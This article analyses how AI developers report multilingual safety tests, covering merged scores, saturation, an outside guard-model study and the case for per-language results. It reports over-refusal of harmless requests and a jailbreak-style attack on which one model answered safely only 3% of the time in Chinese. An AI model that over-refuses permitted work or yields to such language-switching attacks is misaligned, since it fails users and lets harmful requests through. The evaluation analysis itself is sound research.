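The seven languages use six different scripts, so they are a reasonable sample for catching problems that depend on script, but none of them is a low-resource language. Hindi probably has the least web text of the seven, and its share of Common Crawl is still about twice the 0.1% that researchers commonly use as the cutoff for low-resource languages. The sample also omits Spanish and Portuguese, which along with Arabic are the most common languages on ChatGPT after English. Claude's users probably include many Spanish and Portuguese speakers.

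Anthropic revealed slightly more in earlier cards. It wrote in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model handled clearly harmful requests about equally well in all languages, with the lowest rate of harmless responses in English. It also thought the model was somewhat more cautious about harmless requests in some languages than in others. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports "minimal differences" across seven languages. Anthropic (2026) gives safety results in the online summaries of its two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but doesn't name any test languages.

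Other developers have reported safety tests in anything from eight languages to 50.

| Developer and model | Year | Languages in its safety tests | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | 8 | the same eight that Meta supports |
| Cohere, Command A | 2025 | 9 | grading method chosen separately for each language |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 50 | about 187 questions per language on average |
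| Swiss AI, Apertus | 2025 | 12 | a score for each language |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 7 | one score for all languages |

The other four reports date from 2024 and 2025, and most of their developers have since released newer models, so the table doesn't rank the companies' current practice. The number of languages tested is also a weak measure by itself. DeepSeek, for example, tested seven times as many languages as Anthropic, but with few questions in each. Yong and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4.5 and the reports from Meta and Cohere as evidence that companies had made an effort on multilingual safety, but describe the work as limited in scope.

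### What a merged figure can hide

A merged figure does put a limit on how badly a model can do in any one language. If a test has equal numbers of prompts in $L$ languages and the merged failure rate is $\bar r$, the failure rate in a single language can't exceed

$$r_{\max} = L\,\bar r$$

The model reaches this limit if all its failures are in one language. For Opus 5 on harmful requests through the API, the merged failure rate is 3.66%, so the limit is 7 × 3.66%, or about 26%. If the failure rate were instead 2% in six of the languages, it would have to be 13.6% in the seventh to produce the published figure.

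The limit is much tighter when the merged rate is close to zero, so merging hides very little. Opus 5 refused only 0.09% of harmless requests, so it can't have refused more than about 0.6% in any of the seven languages. It gave harmless responses to all the harmful requests about child safety, and therefore did so in each language.

An average can make a serious problem look small. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of this 1.4-point drop came from requests about illegal drugs and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Readers can see this only because Anthropic also reported the results by subject. Similarly, if a model's failure rate rose by 20 points in one of seven languages, its combined rate of harmless responses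 would fall by less than three points.

Anthropic probably has enough data to publish results by language. The Opus 5 figure has a margin of 0.16 points either way, which implies about 53,000 answers if this is an ordinary 95% interval. Many are probably repeated answers to the same prompts, because the handwritten set behind the February tests had only 6,000 prompts. If those 6,000 were split evenly between harmful and harmless requests and among seven languages, each language would have about 430 harmful prompts and a margin of about 1.8 points, which is small enough to tell 2% from 13.6%.

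Results for each policy area in each language would be much less reliable, because each combination would have only about 27 prompts. A model that handled all 27 safely could still have a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

### Why near-perfect scores show so little

Even a full table of scores by language might be less reassuring than it looks. In the February card, Anthropic called its single-message tests "saturated", meaning that recent models score so close to perfect that the tests no longer reveal much about changes in behaviour.

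A saturated test also shrinks the measured gaps between languages. Suppose a language is harder for a language model by 0.5 on every prompt, on the scale of the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues used. On an easy test where the language model responds safely 99.28% of the time in English, it would respond safely 98.8% of the time in the other language, a gap of about half a percentage point. On a hard test where the English rate is 69%, the same 0.5 difference would lower the rate to about 57%, a gap of nearly 12 percentage points.

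Those two English rates match real scores for Opus 5 on suicide and self-harm, though Anthropic didn't report them for English alone. Through the API, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 99.28% of single messages that might signal risk. In longer conversations, where another Claude model played the user, it responded appropriately from start to finish only 69% of the time. The two tests use different standards, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder longer conversations are. Still, differences between languages have much more room to appear at 69% than at 99.28%, which is almost the maximum. On Claude's website, the standing instructions raised the score for longer conversations to 90%.

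Results by language would therefore be most useful for the longer conversations, but these also have the smallest samples. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with 98 scenarios in ten areas of risk and ran each scenario ten times, which is about 100 conversations per area. The margin of error on the 69% figure for Opus 5 suggests a similar number of conversations per area. If testers split 100 conversations evenly among seven languages, each language would get about 14. A score of 69% on 14 conversations is consistent with a true rate from 43% to 87%. Publishing such imprecise figures would confuse readers more than inform them, so Anthropic would first have to run many more conversations in each language.

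The company also tried to make its single-message tests harder. It machine-generated 140,000 new prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and ran them only in English. Opus 4.6 still gave a harmless response to 99.18% of the harmful prompts, so that half was nearly as saturated as before. The harmless prompts separated the models clearly, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing 8.50% of them and Opus 4.6 refusing 0.04%.

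Opus 4.6 refused a smaller share of harmless requests on a new, harder test than on the basic one. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the harder test was only in English and left out one policy area, explosives. If so, some of the over-refusal on the basic test came from other languages. The harder test would have been the best available way to identify those languages if it had covered them.

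### What outsiders found

Outside tests are the only public evidence about languages that developers leave out, and a check on the ones they include. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven leading models, five that answer in text and two that only make images. In their multilingual tests, which covered 18 languages, each of the five text models acted as a guard model and labelled other people's prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. These tests didn't measure how the models themselves answer users.

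The team used two sets of prompts and responses. PolyGuardPrompt has about 29,000 of each in 17 languages and covers general types of harm. ML-Bench has about 14,000 of each in 13 languages and is based on AI regulations and safety guidelines from countries where the languages are spoken. ML-Bench was unpublished at the time, so nobody else could check it.

They scored the models with F1, which combines two kinds of mistake. If a model correctly flags $TP$ unsafe items, misses $FN$ unsafe ones and wrongly flags $FP$ safe ones, then

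$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Scores on PolyGuardPrompt barely differed between languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, scored between 0.84 and 0.88 out of 1 on prompts in all 17 languages. Scores varied widely between languages on ML-Bench, and the table gives F1 for judging responses in six of its 13 languages.

| Model | English | Japanese | Turkish | Hindi | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
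| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models do well in high-resource languages and struggle in lower-resource or culturally distinct ones, such as Japanese and Hindi. But their figures don't fit a simple divide by resources. All five models scored lower in French than in Japanese or Turkish, and four scored lower in French than in Hindi, although French has more than 20 times Hindi's share of Common Crawl.

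The test items may explain some of this. Each language's items reflect different countries' rules, so the French ones may be harder. F1 also changes with the share of unsafe items, even if the judge performs the same. A judge that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half the items are unsafe and 0.73 if a fifth are. Scores in two languages aren't comparable unless both have the same share of unsafe items.

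The low scores still matter to anyone who uses these models as judges. When grading Arabic answers against local rules, the models would make many more mistakes than their English results suggest.

The study's headline "multilingual safety" score for GPT-5.2, 77.50%, appears to be the average of four F1 scores, so it doesn't mean that 77.5% of the model's answers were safe. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for Gemini, Qwen and Doubao. For Grok it gives about 62%, but the published figure is 45.97%, which matches Grok's score in a separate test of regulatory compliance and is probably a copying error. Ma and colleagues also rank Doubao last of the five models, with 51.75%, which is consistent with a score of about 62% for Grok but not with 45.97%.

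The study also reports a more alarming result about the models' own answers. Under one kind of deliberate attack, Grok 4.1 Fast responded safely 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. The team picked this as an extreme example from 30 kinds of attack, so it is weak evidence of how Grok treats ordinary Chinese speakers. It does show that a large gap can exist even in a language with plenty of training text. In a score averaged across seven languages, a 94-point drop in one would lower the average by about 13 points, and readers wouldn't know which language was responsible.

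The study included no Claude model, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's figures, and OpenAI, Google and xAI have released newer models since January. Its 18 languages include none that researchers usually call low-resource, and it left out Persian, which is also missing from Anthropic's seven.

Outside groups can fill gaps in testing, such as the one in Persian, but small samples limit what they can show. A March 2026 comparison by the Anti-Defamation League used 800 Persian and English answers from four chatbots, or 100 per chatbot in each language if they were evenly split. Samples of that size give testers a good chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 25%, but detecting a difference between 10% and 15% would take almost 700 answers in each language. A small outside check that finds no difference therefore can't rule out a moderate one.

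### Whether to publish results by language

Developers don't seem to have explained publicly why they merge or withhold results, so the arguments against publishing are mostly ones they could make.

The most serious objection to publishing safety results by language is that a table of weak languages would help people who want to misuse a model. This objection is strong for weapons and cyberattacks, where an attacker needs only one weak language and may not care which. It is much weaker for ordinary harms, because someone determined to misuse a model can try several languages in an afternoon, and researchers already publish results by language for open models. A company choosing a model for a Korean health service has far more to lose from a single score that combines all languages, because testing every candidate in Korean is expensive. A developer that finds a dangerous weakness could fix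 it before publishing, or report the lowest score without naming the language.

Another reason is commercial. A company that reported unsafe answers to 13% of harmful requests in Korean would attract worse headlines than a rival that had never tested Korean, and would look less safe despite having done more work. This is probably the strongest practical obstacle, and one company can't remove it alone. It would matter less if competitors agreed to report the same languages in the same format at the same time. The New Delhi commitments could have included such an agreement, but press accounts of them mention no duty to publish safety results by language.

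Developers could also argue that scores in different languages aren't comparable, since prompts may differ in difficulty and graders in strictness. That is a good reason not to rank languages by their scores, but two models tested on the same Korean prompts can still be compared, which is usually what a buyer needs. Anthropic already lists older models beside each new one and notes that the older models' scores change when it updates its tests. It could do the same for each language.

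Publishing results by language, like setting a target for the worst-performing language, could tempt developers to test fewer languages. They would gain less from this if they also had to list the languages they support but haven't tested.

Published results let outsiders check a developer's claims. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the five Claude configurations they tested gave unsafe answers most often in English. That result alone could have been due to their prompts or their judge. But Anthropic said in February that English had the lowest rate of harmless responses on a different set of prompts, which makes the finding more believable. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Opus 5 because its card gives no results by language.

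The case for publishing results by language seems clearly stronger for ordinary harms than for the most dangerous subjects. The developer has already run the test, and splitting the results by language takes almost no extra work. Where a sample is too small to support a separate score, the developer can say so and give the number of prompts. It could also state where the prompts came from and who or what graded the answers in each language. For the most dangerous subjects, it could publish only the number of languages it tested and whether all of them met its safety target.
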